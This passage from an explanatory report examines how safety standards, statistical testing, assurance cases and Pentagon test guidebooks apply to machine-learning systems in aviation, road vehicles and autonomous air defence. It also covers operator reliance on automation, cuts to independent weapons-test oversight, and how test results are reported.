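Kalra and Paddock conclude that developers cannot "drive their way to safety" and will also need other methods, such as simulation, tests of chosen scenarios and pilot studies. A simulator could run 300,000 braking trials overnight, but the resulting bound would apply only to failures in the simulator. Someone would still have to show that the simulated pedestrians are enough like real ones.

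### Integrity levels

Engineers faced this problem long before machine learning. An airliner's flight controls must fail so rarely that no flight-test programme could demonstrate the required reliability. Engineers therefore assigned each function an integrity level based on the harm its failure would do, and required stricter development and more evidence at higher levels.

IEC 61508 is the general standard for electronic and software safety functions. A safety function brings equipment to a safe state or keeps it there, for example by shutting a valve when the pressure in a tank gets too high. The standard has four safety integrity levels, or SILs. For functions needed no more than once a year, each level limits the probability of a dangerous failure when they are needed. For functions in more frequent or continuous use, each level limits the rate of dangerous failures per hour. The table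 also shows how much failure-free testing the rule of three would require to support the least demanding rate in each band.

| Level | Failures per demand | Clean demands | Failures per hour | Clean hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 30 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 (34 years) |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 300 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 3 million (340 years) |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 30 million (3,400 years) |
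| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 30,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 300 million (34,000 years) |

Testing can therefore provide a good deal of evidence about a valve that has to close once a year, since a test rig can close it 3,000 times in a week or two. For a function that works continuously, even the lowest level requires 34 years of testing on one machine or a year on 34 machines.

The draft third edition of IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025) keeps 10⁻⁵ per demand and 10⁻⁹ per hour as the lowest target failure rates for a single system, because IEC considers these the lowest rates that relatively complex systems can currently achieve.

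Aviation grades functions from A to E. Level A is for functions whose failure could cause a catastrophe, such as the loss of the aircraft and most people on board. The target for catastrophic failures is fewer than one per billion flight hours. To support that by testing, 1,000 aircraft would have to fly day and night for more than 340 years without a catastrophic failure. Level C is for "major" failures, which reduce safety margins or add noticeably to the crew's work, with a target of fewer than one per 100,000 flight hours.

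The levels also determine how thoroughly developers must test. DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, requires tests at level C to execute every statement in the code. At level B, the tests must also take every decision both ways. At level A, they must also show that each condition within a decision can change the decision's outcome by itself.

The link between such work and a numerical failure rate is less clear. Engineers can estimate the rate of random hardware failures, such as relays wearing out, from the records of many relays. A systematic failure comes from a fault in the design and recurs whenever the same circumstances do. Software does not wear out, so its failures are systematic. IEC acknowledges that the probability of systematic failures "cannot in general be quantified", but it still allows developers who have met all the standard's requirements to claim the target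 failure rate, such as the one for SIL 3, even if nobody has measured the program's actual rate.

### Why learned models fit badly

These methods depend on tracing requirements to code, which reviewers cannot do for a trained model. Often they also lack a full requirement to start from. For example, nobody can fully describe what a pedestrian looks like, which is why developers use machine learning. *Finding Common Ground For Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, 2025) gives similar reasons for using it in aviation, where it can help with perception in poor visibility and other tasks that conventional engineering cannot readily solve.

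Code coverage also loses most of its meaning for neural networks. A typical network repeats the same few lines of multiplication and addition, so processing a single photograph of a pedestrian may execute nearly all of them. The coverage report then shows close to 100 percent after one test, but the network's response to a different pedestrian depends on millions of learned numbers that code coverage doesn't measure.

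ISO/IEC note that mature functional safety standards do not cover AI, and that some explicitly forbid it. A ban is practical for a tank valve, which does not need a neural network, but much less practical for a driverless car.

### Functional safety: sorting the uses of AI

TR 5469, which ISO/IEC published in January 2024, sorts AI by how it affects safety and by how well existing methods can deal with it. ISO/IEC use these levels for the first question:

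| Usage level | Role of the AI |
|---|---|
| A1 | Works inside the safety system and can make its decisions automatically |
| A2 | Works inside the safety system but makes no such decisions, for example in diagnostics |
| B1, B2 | Helps only during development; at B1, the function it helps to develop can decide automatically |
| C | Is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly |
| D | Is separated well enough to have no effect on the safety function |

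An AI system might control a factory robot's arm. If the AI also watches for people and decides when to stop the arm, it is at level A1. If the factory instead installs a conventional light curtain that cuts the power whenever someone breaks the beam, the AI is at level C, because poorly controlled movements can only make the curtain act more often.

The second arrangement requires far less testing. Suppose the AI moves dangerously in 1 in 100 encounters with a worker and the curtain fails in 1 in 10,000. If the two fail independently, both fail in one encounter in a million. The factory can support the figure for the AI with 300 clean trials and the figure for the curtain with conventional engineering. It still has to check for shared causes, such as a power fault that disables the curtain and disrupts the AI. The approach also works only if a simple device can detect the danger, as a light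 curtain detects a person's leg. No equally simple device on a car can detect whether a shape by the road is a child about to run out.

ISO/IEC divide AI technology into three classes. Developers can build and review class I technology using existing safety standards. Class II does not fully fit those standards, but other known methods can provide the properties that safety requires. Class III has no known set of adequate methods. A small decision tree that an engineer can read in full might belong to class I, while a large neural network will usually belong to class II or III.

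The ISO and IEC committees on AI and functional safety are jointly turning the ideas in TR 5469 into a series of Technical Specifications, TS 22440. BSI says they are doing this because the existing general standards do not comprehensively cover safety-critical AI, which makes such AI difficult for industries to adopt. DIN opened its project for Part 1, which contains the requirements, in February 2025. ISO/IEC closed the comment period for the committee draft of Part 3, which covers examples, on 11 April 2026.

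The 2025 draft of the third edition of IEC 61508 applies to class I software as it stands, but to class II software only in combination with TS 22440. For class III, it covers only the hardware that runs the software. IEC (2026) closed the vote on the final draft on 13 November 2026, and the 2010 edition remains the published one. According to IEC, the new software part adds requirements for regression testing, which means rerunning old tests after a change.

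### Aviation: staying at level C

The aviation draft, ARP6983/ED-324, stops at level C and so avoids the most demanding failure rates. SAE International and EUROCAE say they were cautious because the technology is new. The limit also makes the required rate easier to demonstrate. For a rate of one failure in 100,000 flight hours, the rule of three requires 300,000 hours without a failure, which 100 airliners flying 3,000 hours a year would accumulate in one year. The same fleet would need 10,000 years to demonstrate the level A rate.

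Below that ceiling, the draft defines a machine learning constituent as the model, the processing of its data, and the hardware or software that runs them. Developers assure this unit as a whole, against requirements derived from the surrounding system, and use existing standards for the rest of the aircraft. The committee leaves information security and human factors out of the first issue, although a pilot's trust in a wrong answer may be as dangerous as the error itself.

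ED-324 is still a draft. EUROCAE plans supporting information and worked use cases for June 2027, along with a study of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. The committee intends to cover more such techniques in a second issue.

### Road vehicles: errors without a fault

A car whose camera, computer and brakes all work as designed can still hit a pedestrian carrying a surfboard if its AI model was not trained on that shape. ISO's *Road vehicles* (2024), known as ISO/PAS 8800, covers such "output insufficiencies" as well as systematic errors and random hardware errors. It applies to AI in mass-produced road vehicles other than mopeds, and describes properties of AI systems that makers can use to support a claim that a vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. The draft's contents list includes sections on data, system architecture, and choosing metrics and thresholds.

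ISO published ISO PAS 8800 in December 2024 as a Publicly Available Specification, which needs less agreement than a full standard. It remains in force, but ISO marked it for revision on 10 February 2026. Two proposals for a revised specification have lapsed. On 3 March 2026 ISO registered a proposal for general requirements in a full International Standard and another for definitions, both of which are at the first stage. Work on a separate report about applying ISO PAS 8800 to real uses began in June 2026, according to DIN's *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases*.

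### Assurance cases

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use. When the argument is about safety, engineers usually call it a safety case. UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) defines a safety case as an argument for a "compelling, comprehensive and valid claim" that a product is safe for a particular application in a specified environment.

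The argument starts with a main claim and breaks it into smaller ones until evidence can support each of them. Suppose a town wants to run a driverless shuttle on one route. Its operator might argue as follows:

- **Main claim:** the shuttle is acceptably safe on this route, by day, at up to 30 kilometres per hour.
- **Detection:** it misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 pedestrians who step in front of it. Evidence: 3,000 clean trials.
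- **Backup:** if the camera misses someone, a separate radar brakes in time in at least 99 of 100 cases. Evidence: 300 clean trials with the camera switched off.
- **Limits:** the shuttle stops by itself when it gets dark. Evidence: tests at dusk.
- **Reasoning:** the camera and radar fail independently, so together they miss fewer than 1 in 100,000.

An assessor can now challenge each step. If all the trials took place in July, the evidence does not cover people in dark winter coats, and the detection claim is unsupported for half the year. If heavy rain affects both the camera and the radar, the multiplication in the last step is wrong, even if every trial was sound. A checklist might have missed this, because the camera trials and the radar trials would each have passed.

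*Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), the standard known as UL 4600 from the US safety organisation UL, makes the safety case its central requirement. It covers vehicles that drive without human supervision, so developers cannot rely on a person to catch routine errors. It includes long lists of matters for developers to consider, and design teams are expected to add to them. The standard describes its requirements as necessary but possibly not sufficient for an acceptable case. The third edition, from March 2023, added autonomous trucks and is the latest listed in the standard's catalogue entry.

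The draft of IEC 61508 also mentions safety cases, but they argue that developers have met the standard's requirements, while UL 4600 requires an argument that the vehicle is safe. If the IEC 61508 requirements missed something important, a developer could show that it had met them and still be unable to show that the vehicle is safe.

Safety cases have a weakness, which is that the people who write them usually want to find the system safe. The official inquiry into the 2006 loss of a British Nimrod patrol aircraft found that the people who prepared its safety case had widely assumed the aircraft was safe anyway because it had been in service for decades. Assessors need the independence, time and technical knowledge to look for reasons why a safety claim might be false.

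### Does a careful process predict a low failure rate?

Most of the evidence these standards add to testing is about process. It shows, for example, that developers kept test data separate from training data, checked the labels and reviewed the design. Nobody has shown that doing all this well produces a model that fails once in 100,000 trials rather than once in 1,000.

The link is uncertain even for conventional software. An engineer from the teams that maintain IEC 61508 wrote in *IEC 61508 Committee Draft of Edition 3 published* (2022) that almost everyone finds the standard's guidance on the statistical evaluation of software inadequate, but that people disagree widely about what to add. Conventional aircraft software has performed well for decades, but backup systems and pilots contributed to that record, so it does not show how much is due to the process. Learned models in critical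 functions do not yet have a comparable record.

Defenders of process evidence are right that testing alone cannot demonstrate the required failure rates, since nobody can fly 3 billion test hours. But a shortage of test evidence does not make other evidence more informative, and a regulator can also refuse the safety claim or limit the system's use.

An assessor's confidence in a model can depend more on evidence about the process than on the test. Suppose a model is either sound, failing once in 100,000 trials, or bad, failing once in 100. A run of 300 trials without a failure is about 20 times as likely with the sound model as with the bad one, so an assessor who started at even odds would end up 95 percent sure that the model is sound. If the bad model instead fails once in 1,000 trials, the same run is only 1.35 times as likely with the sound model, and the assessor ends up just 57 percent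 sure. An assessor who was already 90 percent sure because of the process evidence would end up 92 percent sure, and almost all of that confidence would come from an untested belief about the process.

Process evidence is stronger when it supports the assumptions behind a test, because it then does not have to predict a failure rate. Records can show whether the maker shipped the version it tested and whether any test images leaked into the training data. If the shipped version was different or test images did leak, even 300,000 failure-free trials can be nearly worthless.

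It therefore makes sense to demand a strict process but limit numerical claims to what trials, service experience and well-tested backups can support. Makers can start with uses where a failure does little harm and move to more dangerous ones as they accumulate hours without failure, provided updates do not keep resetting the count. This is slower than accepting a process certificate, and it will keep some useful systems out of service for years.

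Regulators could also use level C aviation components to test whether stricter process objectives reduce failures. Suppose ten components meet a stricter set of objectives and ten meet a looser set, and each component flies 300,000 hours. If the looser group fails at the target limit of one in 100,000 hours, it will have about 30 failures. If the stricter process cuts that rate to a third, the stricter group will have about ten, a difference too large to attribute to chance.

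## Testing autonomous weapon systems in realistic conditions

Collecting enough trials is as hard for weapon testers as it is for makers of aircraft and cars, and weapon testers must also account for an enemy who wants the system to fail. A classifier with 95 percent recall in the laboratory may therefore do much worse at a real base, even if the laboratory test was done correctly.

Realistic testing is difficult partly because data on real targets is scarce. A car maker can film thousands of pedestrians, but weapons testers cannot obtain large numbers of an enemy's newest drones. They fly stand-ins, such as commercial quadcopters, so the score measures how the system performs against the stand-ins. According to the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), adversaries also conceal their capabilities and mislead American observers,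 so the intelligence used to choose a stand-in is uncertain.

Enemies also adapt after a few failed attacks. They may fly their drones lower, attack at dusk or change a drone's outline, and each change makes the target less like those in the test data. They can also jam the link between radar and camera or hide behind smoke, whereas laboratory recordings usually come from sensors that are working properly. Civilians are even harder to reproduce in tests because safety rules keep bystanders away from live weapons. Testers can therefore rarely stage the most important decisions, such as whether to fire at a drone with a medical helicopter behind it.

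The Department of Defense expects weather, terrain, background traffic, enemy action and friendly forces to combine in billions or trillions of possible ways. Fifteen factors with five settings each produce about 30 billion combinations. Testing each combination once, at one flight every ten minutes, would take about 580,000 years.

Soldiers use weapons in ways that the designers did not plan. Engineers designed the GBU-12 laser-guided bomb for fixed targets such as buildings, but aircrews later worked out how to hit moving vehicles with it. A crew that uses a weapon in a new way can watch the results and adjust. With an autonomous system, testers have to do much of that watching and adjusting.

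### Two Pentagon guidebooks

Two American guidebooks give the fullest public account of how to test autonomous weapon systems. The autonomy guidebook, published in September 2025, covers complete military systems that act physically. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), published that February, covers datasets, the models trained on them and the systems that contain those models. Both are advisory, unlike Directive 3000.09.

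Both guidebooks deal mainly with developmental testing, which happens while engineers can still change the design. Operational testing comes later, when the government tests the system in realistic conditions before full production. The air-defence system is a borderline case for the autonomy guidebook, which excludes decision aids that do not act physically. The methods still apply because a wrong label can lead to a shot.

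The AI guidebook excludes programs that follow only hand-written rules, because ordinary software testing is adequate for them. The Department of Defense considers comprehensive testing no longer feasible for many learned components. Their outputs are hard to predict and can change with small changes in the input, and a computer-vision model may have hundreds of millions of parameters with no clear meaning. Developers also change the system so often that testers struggle to generalise from any one result. The autonomy guidebook recommends combining many partial methods in one assurance case, because no method produces enough evidence alone.

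### From a mission to a test plan

Testers begin by breaking the mission into tasks, because a mission such as "defend the base against drones" is too vague to test. That mission includes detecting an object, tracking it, labelling it, showing the label to the operator and holding fire if the operator refuses permission to shoot. For each decision, the Department of Defense wants requirements to state what information the system needs, how testers will judge the decision and the conditions in which the system must make it. How the system does a task can matter as much as the result. For example, a gun that destroys a drone but swings its barrel across a friendly patrol has not done the task properly.

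Testers start with small parts, such as the camera and the detector it feeds, then test everything involved in perception, then the whole system, and finally the system alongside other systems. Success at one stage does not guarantee success at the next. For example, a tracker and a classifier may each work well alone but fail together because the tracker drops objects whenever the classifier is slow.

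Department regulations also require statistical test design, which gets more information from fewer flights. The base might want to test four factors with two settings each: day or night, clear air or fog, quadcopter or fixed-wing drone, and jamming off or on. That makes 16 combinations. A standard half-size design uses eight of them, chosen so that each setting appears in four. Flying each of the eight 20 times takes 160 flights, instead of 320 for all 16. The team can still compare 80 day flights with 80 night flights, and can compare the two settings of every other factor in the same way.

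A team that flies only eight of the sixteen combinations cannot separate the extra loss of recall when fog and night coincide from the extra loss when jamming and a fixed-wing drone coincide. If it sees such a loss, it has to fly the other eight to find the cause. Any design also leaves out factors that nobody listed, so if the planners never thought of the farmer's crop sprayer, none of the 320 flights would include it.

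### Mixing real and simulated trials

Simulation is the only practical way to cover many combinations of conditions. Militaries distinguish three kinds of trial. In a live trial, real people operate real equipment. In a virtual trial, real people operate simulated equipment, as in a flight simulator. In a constructive trial, the people are simulated too, so the trial can run faster than real time.

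A single exercise can mix all three. For example, one real drone flies towards the base, a pilot in a simulator steers a second, and a computer adds 48 more to the operator's screen. The base can then rehearse an attack by 50 drones without buying 50 drones or firing near anyone.

The autonomy guidebook recommends working in cycles. Testers run large batches of cheap simulations, discard the conditions in which the system obviously succeeds or fails, and use live flights to test the uncertain ones. Then they compare the live results with the simulated ones. A mismatch usually means the simulation is wrong, so engineers fix it and run the batches again.

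Testers validate a simulation by comparing its predictions with live results, and comparing averages is not enough. Suppose a simulator predicts that the system will detect drones at 2 kilometres on average, with a standard deviation of 0.1 kilometres. Live flights give the same average but a standard deviation of 0.5 kilometres. If the gunners need detection by 1.5 kilometres and the distances follow a bell curve, the simulator predicts a late detection in about one in 3.5 million attacks, while the live results imply about one in six. The Department of Defense therefore tells testers to compare the spread as well as the mean, and to look for patterns in the errors.

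Live flights validate a simulator only for the conditions in which they took place. A simulator that matches live flights in clear air may still model fog inaccurately. Running a simulation faster than real time can also make it less realistic, because some decision software works properly only in real time. The best simulations run the exact software that the weapon will carry, but suppliers may refuse to provide it unless the contract requires it.

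Some programmes also set aside too few resources to validate their simulations. The Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E) rejected one test plan and one overall test strategy for this reason in fiscal year 2025, according to its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026). Models of enemy weapons are scarce too. Recent electronic-warfare programmes for ships had only two that the intelligence agencies had validated.

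### Looking for failures on purpose

Boundary testing looks for conditions in which a small change causes a large change in performance. A simulation might show that a system detects 95 percent of drones at a height of 100 metres, 94 percent at 60 metres and 50 percent at 40 metres. The team would learn little from ten more live flights at 100 metres, but ten between 60 and 40 metres would help them locate the drop. The commander could then place a second camera to cover low approaches. This method depends on an accurate simulation. If the simulation models ground clutter poorly, the real boundary may be at 80 metres.

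In adversarial testing, a team plays the enemy. It tries decoys, odd flight paths, jamming and altered drones, adjusting after each attempt. An algorithm can do part of the search for attacks that work. This is the best available substitute for a real opponent, but its results are easy to misread because the method finds weaknesses well but doesn't reliably measure how often they will matter. If 40 of 100 attempts get through, the system will not necessarily miss 40 percent of attacks in war, because the team chose attempts that it expected to work. If none gets through, a real enemy with more time or a better idea might still succeed.

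Testers can also cause faults deliberately, which is called failure path testing. They cut the network, fill the memory or feed the system invalid data, and check that it fails in a controlled way. At the base, they could unplug the camera while the system is tracking an object. The system should then warn the operator that it has lost the picture, rather than leave "not hostile" on the screen.

### Hazard analysis before the first flight

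Some dangers arise even when every part works as designed. Analysts can look for these on paper using system-theoretic process analysis (STPA). They first list the losses they want to avoid, such as the death of a helicopter crew or a drone strike on the barracks. Then they diagram who controls what and what information each controller gets back. They use four standard categories to identify how each control action could be unsafe, then work out what could cause each case.

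| Category | The action "fire" at the base |
|---|---|
| Not given when needed | The operator dismisses a real alarm after a day of false ones |
| Given when it causes harm | The operator approves a shot at a helicopter |
| Too early, too late or in the wrong order | Approval arrives when the drone is above the barracks |
| Stops too soon or lasts too long | The gun keeps firing after a patrol enters the area |

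The autonomy guidebook summarises a 2023 case study by Bowers and Thomas of an uncrewed aircraft controlled by a neural network. The aircraft had already gone through the mandatory airworthiness and safety reviews. A team then applied STPA before the test flights, found 50 more safety-critical issues and made 49 changes to the flight test procedures. The team found, for example, that the handover between human and machine was sometimes ambiguous, and that the manoeuvre meant to return control safely to the human might itself be dangerous.

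The case is good evidence that the mandatory reviews had missed things, but weaker evidence of how much safer the flights became, because nobody flew the unchanged procedures for comparison and some of the 50 issues might never have caused an accident. The quality of an STPA also varies widely depending on who does it. The method gives no probabilities, so testers can use it to decide where to look for dangers but still have to measure how often they occur.

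### A simple monitor with the power to override

Runtime assurance adds a predictable monitor to a complex system. The monitor checks each action against fixed limits while the system runs. If the system is about to cross a limit, the monitor takes over and puts it in a safe state. Like the light curtain around a factory robot, the monitor is simple enough for engineers to check thoroughly.

At the base, a monitor could block any shot into the corridor that medical helicopters use, even if the classifier labeled a helicopter as a drone with complete confidence. The Department of Defense accepts weaker evidence about the autonomy itself when a properly validated monitor of this kind is in place, which is reasonable for dangers that a simple rule can describe.

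No simple rule can determine whether an object is hostile, though, and the safe state is less obvious than in a factory. Holding fire protects the helicopter but leaves the barracks exposed to attack. An enemy who learns the rule can fly down the corridor. If the monitor relies on the same radar as the classifier, a radar fault can make both fail.

Testers should count the monitor's interventions as well as the accidents. If the monitor blocks six dangerous shots in 200 sorties, the rest of the system has failed six times, even though the report can truthfully state that no dangerous shot took place. The next failure may be one that the monitor does not cover.

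### Recording internal decisions during tests

When the system misses a drone, the team needs to know why. The autonomy guidebook recommends what it calls cognitive instrumentation: tools inside the system that record sensor readings, the system's internal picture of its surroundings and the steps towards each decision. (The event logs that a system keeps in service have a different purpose.)

When a drone detection system fails to sound its alarm, the test team needs records of the camera image, the tracker's output and the classifier's score to tell which part failed. If the drone never appears in the camera image, the sensor is at fault. If it appears but the tracker loses it, the tracking software needs work. If the tracker follows it but the classifier gives it a score of 0.62 when the threshold is 0.7, the likely remedies are more training data or a lower threshold.

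Recording has limits, particularly for neural networks. The autonomy guidebook describes a vehicle that appears to recognise stop signs but has learned to stop for a certain shade of red. If it stopped beside a red barn, the record would show "stop sign" but not the reason for the mistake, and testers would have to try other red objects to find the cause. Recording tools also cost money and produce a great deal of data, and they are far easier to build in at the start than to add later.

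### Certifying one task at a time

Task-based certification limits a weapon system's approval to particular tasks and conditions, much as a pilot qualifies to fly by day before flying at night. It avoids a single yes-or-no verdict, which for a complex weapon is either too strict or too generous. The base's system, which detected 99 percent of drones by day and 59 percent at night, could be approved for daytime use while engineers work on its night detection.

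A certificate that shows which conditions lack test evidence is among the more useful ideas in the autonomy guidebook, because it keeps the claim close to the evidence. It also depends on people respecting the limits. The Department of Defense describes a hard case in which commanders badly want a system for a coming operation. Testers have not tried it in some of the expected conditions, and it has already behaved in unintended ways several times, but using it now might save lives. Even with a certificate, the commander still has to decide, and one under attack at night may well switch the system on.

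Certificates also go out of date. The guidebook proposes continuing to test a system after the military has accepted it, with constant monitoring and teams that keep attacking it, because many of the worst failures are too rare to appear earlier. It also suggests plotting failures over time to predict when a system will be good enough. Most models used for these plots assume that the environment stays the same, so the predicted reliability can keep rising even after the enemy switches to a different drone. A system that keeps learning in the field may also lose its ability to handle rare situations after months of routine ones.

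### The operator as part of the system

At the base, a person approves every shot, so the system's error rates depend on the operator as well as the classifier. In the month with 19 correct alarms and 100 false ones, an operator who approves 95 percent of the correct alarms and rejects 90 percent of the false ones would fire at 18 of the 20 drones and at ten harmless objects. Those ten could include a helicopter, depending on which false alarms the operator rejects.

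People tend to rely too much on a machine that is usually right. In 1999 the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published an experiment in which student volunteers performed a simulated flight task. One group had only accurate gauges. The other had the same gauges and a computer that announced problems and recommended actions but was occasionally wrong. When the computer failed to announce a problem, its users responded correctly 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for the group without it. When it recommended a wrong action, its users followed the recommendation in about 65 percent of cases, although the gauges showed it was wrong.

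These percentages will not carry over to the base because students in a laboratory are not trained air defenders. The base can still use the same design, which tests people with and without the aid. This shows whether the machine makes the team better, which cannot be determined from the machine's score or the operator's opinion.

Trained crews can mistake friendly aircraft for threats. In March 2003 an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, and the operators had about a minute to decide whether to fire. British investigators found that the Patriot crew's training had concentrated on recognising generic threats and had not taught them to identify false alarms.

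Tests can easily leave out time pressure, even though it is easy to measure. A drone that flies at 20 metres a second and triggers an alarm at 1,000 metres takes 35 seconds to reach 300 metres, the last point at which the gun can safely hit it. If the label takes two seconds to appear, the operator has 33 seconds left. An operator who needs 11 seconds to examine each object can examine three. If ten drones arrive together, the operator has to approve most of the shots without examining the targets or let most of the drones through.

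Testers can check whether operators catch errors by inserting wrong labels into an exercise without warning the operators. The errors have to be about as rare as in real use, because people who see a mistake every few minutes stay alert. By the failure-free bound, showing that operators miss fewer than about 1 percent of errors takes 300 inserted errors, all of them caught. At one error per shift, the test takes 300 shifts. These should be spread across many operators, because one unusually careful person could produce a perfect result.

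Most testing falls well short of realistic conditions. The Department of Defense acknowledges that its measures of how people and autonomous systems work together are neither comprehensive nor mature, and it wants measures that go beyond questionnaires. DOT&E, however, considers surveys often the only way to assess workload, fatigue and frustration. Both positions make sense because they apply to different questions. Operators can report in a survey that they are exhausted, but they can't report how many false alarms they approved because they don't know.

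### Who checks the testers

Programme managers and manufacturers both want their weapons to pass tests. In the 1980s Congress made an independent office, the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), responsible for overseeing realistic tests and reporting the results to Congress and the defence secretary. By law, the office must approve the operational test plans of major weapon programmes.

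In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to cut its civilian staff and drop functions that duplicate other work or that the law does not require, according to *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress. His memorandum left the office with 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader. *Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump's Pentagon* (Albon, 2025) cites sources who said the decision was at least partly a reaction to the office's plans to oversee testing of Golden Dome, the planned American missile shield.

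The office's annual report of March 2026 covers the fiscal year that ended four months after the order. It lists 173 systems under oversight and 28 evaluations of individual systems. The office judged testing adequate in 16 of 26 cases, partly adequate in six and inadequate in four. These results are close to its record over the previous nine years, but its verdicts on the weapons themselves changed more.

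| Verdict | Fiscal year 2025 | Previous nine years |
|---|---|---|
| Effective in operation | 4 of 11 (36%) | 89 of 167 (53%) |
| Suitable (reliable, available, safe) | 3 of 13 (23%) | 77 of 159 (48%) |
| Survivable | 6 of 12 (50%) | 40 of 132 (30%) |

These figures do not show that American weapons suddenly got worse. If the true share of effective systems were still 53 percent, four or fewer out of 11 would be effective about one year in five by chance. The fall in suitability is less likely to be chance, but DOT&E evaluates different systems each year. It is more worrying that DOT&E could not reach a full verdict in ten of the 28 reports because early fielding and early tests had produced too little data.

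The office also lists what test ranges lack for realistic tests, including modern jammers, stand-ins for enemy aircraft and enough connected airspace for long-range weapons. It wants more people with skills in software integration and data analysis to measure the risks of AI-enabled systems. It plans to study how the recent staff cuts have affected expertise across the department.

GAO has since found that staff cuts meant weapons were reaching soldiers with "undocumented shortfalls", according to *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (Scanlon, 2026). A commander who knows about a weakness can plan around it, for instance by posting extra gunners at night. If nobody has documented the weakness, the enemy may be the first to find it. In August the Pentagon also scrapped its public weapons-testing reports, according to *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing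 reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026). Officials said the cuts to the office would save money, while critics warned of costly mistakes. Without public reports, outsiders cannot make comparisons like the one in the table.

### The case for faster testing

Slow testing can also kill people. Suppose the base's present defences stop 60 percent of drones and the new system would stop 80 percent. If 20 drones attack each month, a six-month delay for further tests would let through 24 more drones. Testers who count only the accidents that a new weapon might cause will overlook this harm.

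Delay also makes tests less relevant. GAO found that 79 major American weapon programmes were expected to take about 12 years on average to deliver a first capability, up from about ten in 2019. A drone classifier that took that long would be tested against drones that are no longer in use.

According to GAO, programmes start with optimistic assumptions and tests reveal the problems late, when they are expensive to fix, so it does not put most of the blame on testing. GAO wants testers involved when a programme is first planned, repeated rounds of testing, regular feedback from users, and access to the maker's digital twin (a computer model that matches the actual product) and digital thread (the linked data about its design). Pentagon policies largely lacked these practices for the two types of programme that receive most of the money. In nearly half of the programmes GAO examined, officials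 had not asked testers for input on the acquisition strategy. Air Force testers said that getting data and models from a contractor had sometimes taken an extra year of negotiation.

GAO made 13 recommendations. Three asked the Secretary of Defense to give testers an early say in acquisition strategies, plan repeated testing with digital tools, and build continuing user feedback into test plans. GAO repeated these three for the Air Force, the Army and the Navy. The thirteenth asked for the same early say for testers in the department's acquisition policies. The Pentagon agreed with seven, partly agreed with five and rejected the one on user feedback in the Navy.

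Faster acquisition requires testers to join earlier and stay longer. In November 2025 Hegseth ordered changes to speed up acquisition, including simpler test requirements and less test oversight. GAO had already finished its analysis and did not assess these changes. Simpler requirements may remove real duplication, such as separate flights by the contractor and the government to answer the same question. One shared flight can serve both if the government's evaluators help to plan it and receive the raw data. If they receive only the contractor's summary, the government loses its independent check.

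The base could start using the system by day, where the evidence is good, and keep its gunners on duty at night while an independent team finishes the night test flights. This would give the base much of the benefit of early fielding, provided the team still has the staff to fly at night and the authority to report a bad result.

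## Reporting results and documenting systems

A buyer who did not attend a test has to rely on the report. Suppose the maker of the air-defence classifier advertises it as "99 percent accurate". The figure might come from the month in which the classifier labelled 9,919 of 10,020 objects correctly. It would then be true, but it would not tell the base how many drones got through or whether anyone flew at night. If that month was a planned trial in which a test team flew the drones, an adequate report entry might look like this:

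| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | Classifier version 3.2.1, alarm threshold 0.7 |
| Task | Label each object that the radar tracks "hostile drone" or "not hostile" |
| Data | 20 flights by the test team with two types of quadcopter; 10,000 birds, farm drones and aircraft; no overlap with the training data |
| Setup | The base's own radar, cameras and computer; no jamming; 16 drone flights by day and four at night |
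| Runs | One live pass, 1 to 30 June |
| Results | 19 of 20 drones detected (15 of 16 by day, 4 of 4 at night); 100 false alarms from 10,000 harmless objects; 19 of 119 alarms correct |
| Uncertainty (95%) | Recall 75 to 99.9 percent; false-alarm rate 0.8 to 1.2 percent |
| Scoring rule | The first label counts; a label that takes more than two seconds counts as an error; flight plans show which objects were hostile |
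| Excluded cases | Five drones that flew below the radar's view; with them, the system detected 19 of 25 (76 percent) |
| Departures from the plan | The team planned ten night flights and cancelled six because of fog |
| Who | The maker paid for the trial and ran it; a ministry engineer watched 12 of the 25 flights |

This entry supports a much weaker claim than the advertisement makes. With only 20 drones, the result is compatible with a recall of 75 percent. The perfect score at night is weak evidence, because a classifier with a night recall of 59 percent would detect four drones out of four about one time in eight. The intervals also treat the objects as independent, so if one flock of gulls produced 500 of the tracks, the real uncertainty about false alarms is larger.

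Testing laboratories already follow a standard for reports, ISO/IEC 17025, and its 2017 edition covers tests of everything from concrete to blood samples. Each report must identify the customer, the method, the item and any deviations from the method, and state that the results relate only to the items tested. Under the 2020 CONSORT-AI guideline, researchers who run clinical trials of AI should report the algorithm's version, how they handled poor-quality inputs and any analysis of the algorithm's errors.

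Reports can easily name the wrong version of a system because makers often change software between the test and the release. When users complained about OpenAI's language model GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, an OpenAI employee partly blamed changes the company made in the last days before launch. Some early reviewers had tried the model before those changes, and nobody tested it again before launch, according to TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026).

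The number of runs matters most for systems that can answer the same question differently each time. NIST's AI 800-3, a February 2026 publication on statistics, distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on the wider pool of similar questions. A model that answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, with the same answers on every run, has an accuracy of exactly 80 percent on those questions. If the questions are a random sample, its accuracy on the wider pool could still be anywhere from about 72 to 88 percent, and more runs would not narrow that range. A report that gives a margin of error should therefore state which of the two accuracies the margin applies to.

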